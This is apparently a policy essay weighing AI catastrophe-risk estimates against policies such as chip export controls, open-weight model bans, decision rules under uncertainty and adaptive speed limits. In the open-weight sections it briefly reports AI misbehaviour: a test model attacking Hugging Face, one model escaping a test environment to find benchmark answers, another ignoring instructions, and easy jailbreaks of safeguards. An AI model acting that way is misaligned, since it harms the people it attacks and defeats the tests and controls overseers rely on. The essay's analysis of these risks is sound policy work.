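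Most of the gain at high risk comes from using the lead to be careful. If the United States races regardless, controls add only 0.035 at a risk of 50% and 0.007 at 90%. Trump has said he wants to keep the lead because winning is what matters, so there is little hope that he would use it to be careful. The Institute for Progress also proposes more electricity and easier construction of data centres to extend the lead. Those measures would speed up American AI too, so someone who puts the risk at 90% has much less reason to support them.

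### How large is the lead?

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that R1, a model released in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. The AI Futures Project's more recent figure is four to eight months, but these figures come from different groups, so they can't establish a trend.

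Chip controls seem to hold Chinese companies back. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but chip bans. In testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that governments can control in the gap between American and Chinese AI. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but DeepSeek's chief executive had no such reason to emphasize the effect of chip bans.

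Loopholes and smuggling have both weakened the controls, as Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June. One loophole let Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

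### Do controls spoil agreements?

In his September essay, Amodei asked for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chips for China. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks which capabilities count as a lead and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He adds that if AI is powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, Americans may not stay in control of it either. Believing that AI will be very powerful can therefore make losing look worse and catastrophe look more likely, and these two effects push the choice in the invented example in opposite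 directions.

This objection is stronger the more likely a deal would be without controls. Suppose controls rule out an agreement that would slow both countries equally and so leave the United States with its 80% chance of winning. The table shows how likely that agreement would have to be without controls for the controls to do more harm than good.

| What the agreement achieves | Risk 10% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% |
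|---|---|---|---|
| Removes half the risk | Controls always better | 62% | 57% |
| Removes four-fifths of the risk | 92% | 37% | 25% |

Few people would put the odds of a strong deal as high as 92%, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% can support chip controls with little worry. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and the odds of a strong deal at one in three should oppose controls that would prevent it. Chip controls therefore belong on a low-regret list only if they still allow a deal.

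Trade restrictions might even help bring about a deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of trade restrictions to get a mutual one. For this to work, the United States would have to be willing to ease the restrictions in return, and so give up some of the lead they protect.

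An American government that puts the risk at 10% would probably refuse those terms. In the example, a deal that gave each country an equal chance of winning would be worth 0.65 to the United States even if it removed all the risk, which is less than the 0.77 from racing. If the government puts the risk at 90%, an equal deal that removed four-fifths of the risk would be worth 0.53, compared with 0.29 for caution alone.

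Some evidence suggests that controls and limited cooperation can coexist. Amodei noted in November that the White House had taken steps during the Chinese president's visit to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline commits both sides to far less than a slowdown does.

### Why company leaders build what they fear

Amodei estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10–25%, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, estimates it at around 20%, yet both continue to build advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that holding back would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

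The argument about authoritarian powers is a better reason for a country to keep up with China than for any one company to race. If Anthropic slowed down alone, another American company would probably win. If a safe win by that company is worth 0.9 as much as a safe win by Anthropic, racing is better in the invented example only when the risk is below about 11%. A risk estimate of 10–25% can therefore justify racing against a feared dictatorship, but hardly against OpenAI or Google.

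Amodei also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends heavily on how companies build it and is not fixed, and that a careful company can lead others to be more careful. Anthropic asks people who join because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often then take more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

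He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. As with safety research that speeds up AI, an estimate of the risk of catastrophe cannot show whether joining the race does good. That depends on how large the strategy's good effect is compared with the speedup, and nobody has measured either. Amodei's account of recruiting gives some reason to believe in the good effect. But he also reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, including at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

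A more cynical explanation is money. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. But Musk also welcomed the proposal, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, which Karpf considers to be behind. Anthropic also committed, without waiting for its rivals, to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Self-interest probably explains part of the leaders' behaviour, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

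A chief executive who puts the risk at 20% can, without contradiction, keep building while asking for rules that slow everyone down, since stopping alone may achieve little. Amodei says some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and need government support. On 29 September, Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House around an AI accord. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". According to Amodei, the accord also encouraged other companies to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

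## Restricting open-weight models

Some American and Chinese AI companies publish their models' trained parameters, or weights. In the summer of 2026, the United States was considering a ban on these open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. The case for a ban depends more on which catastrophe someone has in mind than on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

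### A release that nobody can take back

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked distribution of two Anthropic models after reports of a way around one model's safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The administration could not have done the same with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A company can't recall a model's weights once it has released them, but if it waits, it can still release them later.

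Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The chairmen of two congressional committees say this costs a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that anyone can run GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on eight advanced chips in a warehouse. No provider would see what they were doing with it.

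Open models also have benefits. More than 200 companies and other organisations have signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that open models let small firms and universities build on advanced AI cheaply, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed, even though they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not.

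The signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open models, supports this. The attacker turned out to be a closed model that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with closed models, but those models' safeguards blocked their work. In an account quoted by Willison, they complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". They switched to their own copy of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what was happening.

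Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes. Developers of closed models could meet part of this need by approving trusted defenders in advance, but many victims would not have signed up before an attack.

### How much harm does an open model add?

The usual test for a release is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and other tools. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere for free, one more open model adds little risk. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, reasoned this way after the Hugging Face attack, saying there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

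Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking. In July, British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, but the best models did so about 20 times.

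Those results make the marginal risk look small, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker model that complies may therefore be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses.

By August the gap had narrowed. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding security flaws, slightly above the 83.8% of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 was still much worse at turning flaws into working attacks. In six hours it completed 130 attack-development tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 complex attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex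 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the contrast. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

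Criminals use open models. An attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get GLM-5.2 to help them. These examples don't establish the marginal risk of open models, meaning how many attacks would have failed without them.

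The hacking results, such as those on bank break-ins, also don't measure the risk of a pandemic or human extinction. The likeliest way for a small group to cause a catastrophe is probably an engineered pathogen, and there is much less evidence about that. The mid-2025 finding that AI did not significantly help novices concerns AI in general, so it can't show what open models add.

A series of small marginal risks can also add up to a large one. Moonshot's October model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81% on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws. An open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so by this measure the release added nothing to what was freely available. But three months earlier, Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival's, each release can appear to add little risk while the total danger keeps rising. A fairer assessment would also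 compare the new model with a fixed level of ability.

### Why 50% can support a ban less than 10%

In a hypothetical example, Helen puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She attributes eight percentage points to small groups misusing AI and two to AI systems taking control. David puts the risk at 50%, with two points from misuse and 48 from takeover.

Suppose a worldwide ban on open-weight models would halve the risk from misuse and do nothing about takeover. It would remove four percentage points of risk for Helen, who puts the total at 10%, but only one for David, who puts it at 50%, so the risk reduction r in the break-even formula is 0.4 for her and 0.02 for him. Helen should support the ban if it gives up less than about 4.3% of the value of a good outcome, and David if it gives up less than about 2%. They should therefore disagree about a ban that gives up 3%, with Helen in favor.

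This assumes that avoiding a disaster caused by misuse leads to a good outcome. If a takeover could still follow, David would gain only about half a point. Growiec and Prettner's formula leaves out misuse, so someone who uses it would see no benefit from this ban.

### Does openness make losing control more likely?

David's answer could change if open models also affect the risk of takeover. One worry is that nobody can recall an open model that turns out to have dangerous goals. A company can correct a closed model for every user at once, but old copies of an open model remain in use. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

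Open models also help rivals catch up. During an international slowdown, a group that wanted to cheat could start from the best open model and skip most of the initial training. It would then probably need fewer chips, so inspectors would find it harder to detect.

On the other hand, outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings, which developers of closed models rarely allow. The industry letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows that keeping the weights private doesn't by itself keep a model under control. Openness might also make it harder for a few people to use AI to seize permanent power, although it would give the means to more people who might try.

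No one has measured any of these effects well, and together they could favor the ban or weigh against it. The table shows how much they matter for Helen and David. Each cell gives the amount of risk the ban removes and the largest share of a good outcome worth giving up for that reduction.

| Effect of the ban on takeover risk | Helen (10%) | David (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by a tenth | 4.2 points, 4.5% | 5.8 points, 10% |
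| Lowers it by a twentieth | 4.1 points, 4.4% | 3.4 points, 6.4% |
| None | 4 points, 4.3% | 1 point, 2% |
| Raises it by a twentieth | 3.9 points, 4.2% | Adds 1.4 points, so never worthwhile |

David's view of the ban depends mainly on the argument about takeover, which Helen can almost ignore. If the ban raised takeover risk by more than about a fiftieth, perhaps by holding back safety research, he should oppose it even if it had no other drawback.

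Much outside research can use models somewhat behind the frontier, so restricting only the most capable ones would preserve a good part of the benefit. Some would still be lost, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger models.

### A ban in one country

The strongest open models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by only a few months. The congressional chairmen think it is no longer safe to assume even a six-month gap in hacking ability, since GLM-5.3 came out five months after an American model with comparable skills.

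If the United States banned only American releases, attackers could keep using Chinese models. If such a ban removed a twentieth of the misuse risk instead of half, it would be worth 0.4 points to Helen and 0.1 to David. Helen should then accept it only if it gave up less than about 0.4% of a good outcome, and David only if it gave up less than about 0.2%. American researchers and businesses would still lose their own country's open models.

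The government could also forbid Americans to use Chinese models, but criminals would ignore the rule. The chairmen's report recommends a narrower restriction, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, along with systematic testing of the models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These measures could reduce the danger of hidden flaws and of depending on a hostile country, but they would do little to stop an attacker elsewhere from using the same models.

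A ban on American models might deepen that dependence. Companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairmen therefore want an American open-weight programme as well. A bill before Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Politicians worried about China and the companies behind the industry letter both broadly want to promote American open models, which is the opposite of banning them.

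A US restriction could prevent much more misuse if China stopped releasing its best models, because American models might then become the strongest open ones. For now, Chinese developers have commercial reasons to keep releasing them. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked computing power. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model for their own customers. But the chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

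### Testing, delay, filtering and thresholds

One option short of a ban is for governments or developers to test a model before its weights are released. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers published their results on 23 July, so even a short gap between launch and weight release can leave time for a useful test. Tests need to cover the model without its safeguards and after further training, since attackers can obtain both versions. They reduce the risk only if a bad result leads someone to change or withhold the model.

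A delay gives defenders time to prepare. Before comparable models spread, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai also first gave GLM-5.3 only to chosen security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A delay helps more when defenders work faster. If they halve the remaining exposure every six months, they remove 29% of it in another three months, compared with only 8% if halving takes two years. Delay is probably more useful against hacking, where defenders can repair software quickly, than against engineered diseases.

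Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want the model to extend what freely available models can do. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks on the company's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 81% for the released model. The filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model was still far more dangerous than Kimi K3.

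The small effect is not surprising, because someone good at writing and repairing software already has many of the skills needed to attack it. Filtering may work better in biology, since a model can write excellent code without information on how to grow a virus. In either field, a user who has the missing material could train the model on it. Still, filtering seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

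A capability threshold would restrict only models that can do something dangerous that existing open models can't. This fits the low-regret criteria of Fist and colleagues much better than a ban, which would cover harmless models, slow the spread of existing AI and strengthen the few companies that sell closed models. The risk guidelines that Fist and colleagues want from CAISI would also cover whether a company should release a model that reaches a threshold. But a single developer can defeat a threshold, because once anyone publishes a model above it, holding back similar models achieves little.

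The table compares these options for Helen and David, using invented figures and assuming that the options have no effect on takeover. The last two columns give the change in expected value, where a good outcome is worth 100.

| Policy | Misuse risk removed | Good outcome given up | Helen | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ban | 50% | 3% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| American ban | 5% | 1% | −0.5 | −0.4 |
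| Worldwide limit above a threshold | 40% | 0.5% | +2.7 | +0.5 |
| Worldwide three-month delay | 15% | 0.1% | +1.1 | +0.2 |
| Filtered training data | 5% | 0.05% | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The last three options are better than inaction for both people, and also for someone who puts the total risk at 90% and the misuse risk at two percentage points. They are robust as long as their drawbacks stay this small and misuse is a real part of the danger. Testing is robust for the same reason. The worldwide ban is better than inaction for one of the two people and worse for the other, and the American ban is worse than inaction for both.

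The figures for a threshold and a delay hold only if Chinese developers take part. If only American companies took part, the benefit would be smaller, but so would the loss, because few American open models would be near the threshold. An American ban, by contrast, would give up every American open model, including those that add little to the danger.

A legal power to block open releases has the same drawbacks as requiring approval for AI models in general, but it is easier to defend if it applies only above a threshold that outside experts can check. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses limits on open models as its example of a policy that governments must justify to the people it disadvantages. A government could justify such limits more easily by showing that a model had broken into a test network than by citing someone's estimate that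 the risk of catastrophe is 10% or 90%.

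## Choosing when nobody can agree on the number

A government that restricts AI because of an estimated risk of catastrophe has to explain where the estimate came from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no forecaster can explain such an estimate well enough to justify a costly law.

Forecasters usually justify a probability by pointing to similar past events. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group called a reference class. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.

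A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past events. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often to expect a much larger one. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress or of how people would respond to it.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. It is hard to tell from track records whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse than a colleague who always reports the true probability.

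This example is about probabilities below 1%, so it matters less for a choice between 10% and 90%. A forecaster who habitually said 90% when the true probability was 10% would be noticeably wrong after a handful of questions. But the lack of similar events is a problem at any level of risk, because someone who predicts elections well may predict superintelligence badly.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

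Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

The first commenter on their essay accepted this test but asked why governments shouldn't also check that a policy helps if the risk is high. The commenter also doubted that anyone could call the risk impossible to estimate and still be confident that restrictions would raise it.

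This is a good reply. If nobody knows the risk, nobody can assume it is low, and testing policies only at the low end would reject some very useful ones. The hypothetical package of safety research and disclosure rules gives up 1% of the value of a good outcome, so it does slight harm if there is no danger. But if the risk is 90%, the package nearly triples the chance of a good outcome, from 10% to 28%. Testing only at the high end would be just as one-sided, since the hypothetical moratorium would pass easily.

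Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument from legitimacy, that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a moratorium, but a weaker one to public spending on tests or research, which doesn't forbid anything. Häggström's point about consent is a similar argument for the other side.

Another commenter objected that AI risk has no clear baseline. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody deflects it. But AI companies already try to make their products controllable, so it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean. This matters less when judging one policy at a time, since each policy has its own baseline.

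### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts report the strength of the evidence as well as a probability. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the idea with a die.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so your *belief* that the die will land on a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its *plausibility*, meaning 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had seen all six, the three numbers would be the same.

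An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence, so an expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance would report 25%. An expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance would report the same number. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is the evidence for it plus the ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

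Belief and plausibility can help sort policies. Suppose an expert's belief in catastrophe is 10% and its plausibility is 90%. The invented package breaks even at about 5%, so it is worth having wherever the truth lies between the two numbers. Adding the moratorium breaks even at 58%, so the evidence can't settle whether to add it. (Lohn warns that belief and plausibility don't always work as lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly when they combine experts who disagree.)

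The method has trouble combining the beliefs of several experts. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both attribute the remainder to ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both treat the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn concedes that the formulas can produce paradoxical results, and that the experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

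His practical advice is simpler and seems sound. Officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. That would at least distinguish an expert with good reasons for saying 25% from one who has almost no idea. Officials would still need a way to decide on policies like the moratorium, whose break-even point lies between the two limits.

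### Worst-case choice and least regret

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how to choose without probabilities. Decision makers first drop any option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some, a step almost everyone accepts. They then choose among the remaining options using one of several reasonable rules, none of which is best.

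In the invented example, the package is better than inaction at 10%, 50% and 90% risk, so inaction can be ruled out. Neither remaining option is better than the other at all three risk levels, so the choice between them depends on the decision rule.

Worst-case choice means taking the option whose worst result is best. Least maximum regret means taking the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice. The table applies both rules to the three options.

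| Choice | Regret at 10% | Regret at 50% | Regret at 90% | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Package | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Package plus moratorium | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

A government that wants the least regret should adopt the package alone, while one that cares only about the worst possible outcome should add the moratorium. The two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases, but people sometimes confuse them, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out.

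Choosing by the worst case makes the decision depend on which cases are on the list. Without the 90% case, the worst result is 0.59 for the package and 0.55 for the package plus the moratorium, so the government should no longer add the moratorium. With the 90% case included, the government acts as if the risk were certainly 90%, however unlikely it thinks that is. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which discusses models that combine climate science with economics, says decisions made this way are often too conservative. The rule also doesn't reliably favour caution about AI. Someone who added a case in which a moratorium leads to permanent tyranny, and valued that outcome at zero, would reject the moratorium under the same rule.

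The least-regret rule is less extreme, but it also depends on which probabilities are included. When the choice is whether to add the moratorium to the package, minimising the largest regret means acting as if the risk were at the midpoint of the range. A range of 10% to 90% has a midpoint of 50%, which is below the 58% at which adding the moratorium breaks even, so the rule leaves it out. For someone who rules out any risk below about 25%, the midpoint rises to about 58%, and the rule starts to favour the moratorium. People who can't agree on a probability may therefore end up arguing about the ends of the range instead.

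Adding an option can change the result even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose the government could also combine the package with a permanent ban that removes all the risk but gives up 45% of the value of a good outcome. At a 90% risk, the ban would be the best choice, which raises the package's largest regret from 0.17 to 0.27. The moratorium's largest regret stays at 0.25 and the ban's is 0.37, so the government should now add the moratorium.

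The least-regret rule doesn't always favour the milder policy either. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses it to rank climate policies across 100 versions of a climate and economic model. As its title indicates, guarding against errors in the model favours faster cuts in emissions.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Both rules turn a list of cases into a single answer. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a method from the research organisation RAND that uses the cases to improve the options as well. They call it robust decision making, and it has four steps:

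1. The people involved agree on their goals, the available choices and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, to see how a proposed plan performs.
3. They look for the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail.
4. They compare the plan with alternatives, and go back to the first step if someone can think of a better one.

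Lempert and colleagues call their method running the analysis backward. They start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for another to be better, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan.

They used the method to help a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The plan failed to meet its cost target in about 120 of 200 cases. High costs came mainly in cases where rainfall dropped by at least 10%, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The agency considered keeping the same plan but checking every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and responding if it was. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version with a few extra projects that failed in 25 cases, and won support for it even from customers who doubted climate change.

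Another case is closer to the dispute over AI, because it depended on what governments would do later. In 2007, Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies found that the guarantee would be costly for taxpayers, but they assumed that a future Congress would give nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found, without needing a precise estimate of the chance of an attack, that the guarantee saved taxpayers money in most cases where Congress did compensate those victims.

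We can use a small version of the method to test a halt to AI development at five levels of baseline risk (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), varying how much of the risk the halt removes and how much of a good outcome it gives up. The table shows at how many of the five levels the halt is better than inaction.

| Good outcome given up | Removes 5% of the risk | Removes 20% | Removes 50% | Removes 80% |
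|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The halt is better in 57 of the 80 cases. Most of the other 23 involve a low risk, a halt that removes little of the risk, or one that gives up a lot. A halt that gives up at most 5% and removes at least a fifth of the risk is better in 29 of 30 cases. People who disagree about the risk could therefore make progress by asking whether anyone can design such a halt.

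The fourth step can also reduce regret. Suppose the package also included a shorter halt that gives up 10% of a good outcome and removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The expanded package's largest regret across the original range is 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the original package. It is slightly worse than the original package at 10% and slightly worse than the full moratorium at 90%, but better than both at 50%.

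The weak point in applying this method to AI is the simulation model. The water agency's analysts knew a good deal about rain and pipes, but every figure in the last table for how much a halt achieves is a guess. Running the model a thousand times doesn't make those guesses more accurate, though it does show which ones matter.

Mengesha thinks AI companies' safety policies need this kind of test because a policy built on one forecast leads either to gridlock, when people reject the forecast, or to overconfidence. RAND has since applied similar thinking to national strategy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and keeping its long-term options open, rather than on winning the race or restricting the pace of progress.

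### If-then commitments

The water agency gained most from a promise to check and respond. The equivalent in AI is an if-then commitment, such as a responsible scaling policy, that takes effect when tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability. Mengesha says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear triggers of this type, and the policies he examined include firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards.

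The earlier example of being ready to slow down can show how people with different estimates might disagree about where to set a trigger. The chance of catastrophe is either 90% or 2%, and slowing down halves it but gives up a tenth of a good outcome. Suppose a sensitive trigger goes off 90% of the time in the dangerous case and 30% in the safe one, while a strict trigger goes off 50% and 5% of the time. The table shows how much each policy gains over never slowing down, where a good outcome is worth 100.

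| Policy | Estimate 10% | Estimate 50% | Estimate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict trigger | +1.4 | +10.6 | +19.8 |
| Sensitive trigger | +0.8 | +18.2 | +35.6 |
| Slow down at once | −4.5 | +17.5 | +39.5 |

Each person has a different favourite, but all three prefer either trigger to doing nothing. The sensitive trigger also has the lowest maximum regret, at about 4, compared with 6 for slowing down immediately and 20 for the strict trigger. It is a natural compromise because someone who puts the risk at 10% gives up very little by accepting it.

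### Speed limits that move with the evidence

A trigger changes the rules at a few fixed points. A regulator could instead adjust a limit continuously as it learns more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) shows that continuous adjustment is the safest approach in one model of regulation.

In the model, a technology is either good or harmful, and a company decides each period how far to scale it up but can't scale it back down. The company and the regulator both learn about the danger as the company scales up and as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know how much more. The company is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because it would get much of the profit and suffer little of the harm, and the regulator doesn't know exactly how much more willing.

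The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only its own information, and makes that path the limit. The limit moves as new evidence arrives, and the company pays no tax or penalty while it stays below the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax, subsidy or other rule of this general kind can guarantee the regulator a better result in the worst case than an adaptive speed limit. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator does as well under the limit as it would by running the company itself. If the company goes slower than the limit, it sees value in holding back, and a more cautious regulator should be glad. They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, an adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. This helps in practice because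 companies have less reason to take a rule seriously if they expect the government to drop it.

An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why a tax is riskier than a firm limit. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a one-in-five chance of a visible accident at each step of its development. After five steps without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 25%. A company that tolerates a 50% risk would have continued throughout, growing more confident at each step, while a regulator that tolerates only 20% would have wanted it to stop the whole time. A tax might not stop the company, and in the worst case the harm has no upper limit. The problem is greatest for dangers that give few small warnings before a large disaster, and many people imagine losing control of AI in this way.

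The worst-case guarantee protects a regulator that doesn't know what the company knows or wants, but the two still start from the same estimate of the danger. A regulator that starts at 10% would therefore set a faster limit than one that starts at 90%. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals in other countries, and it assumes the regulator can enforce the limit.

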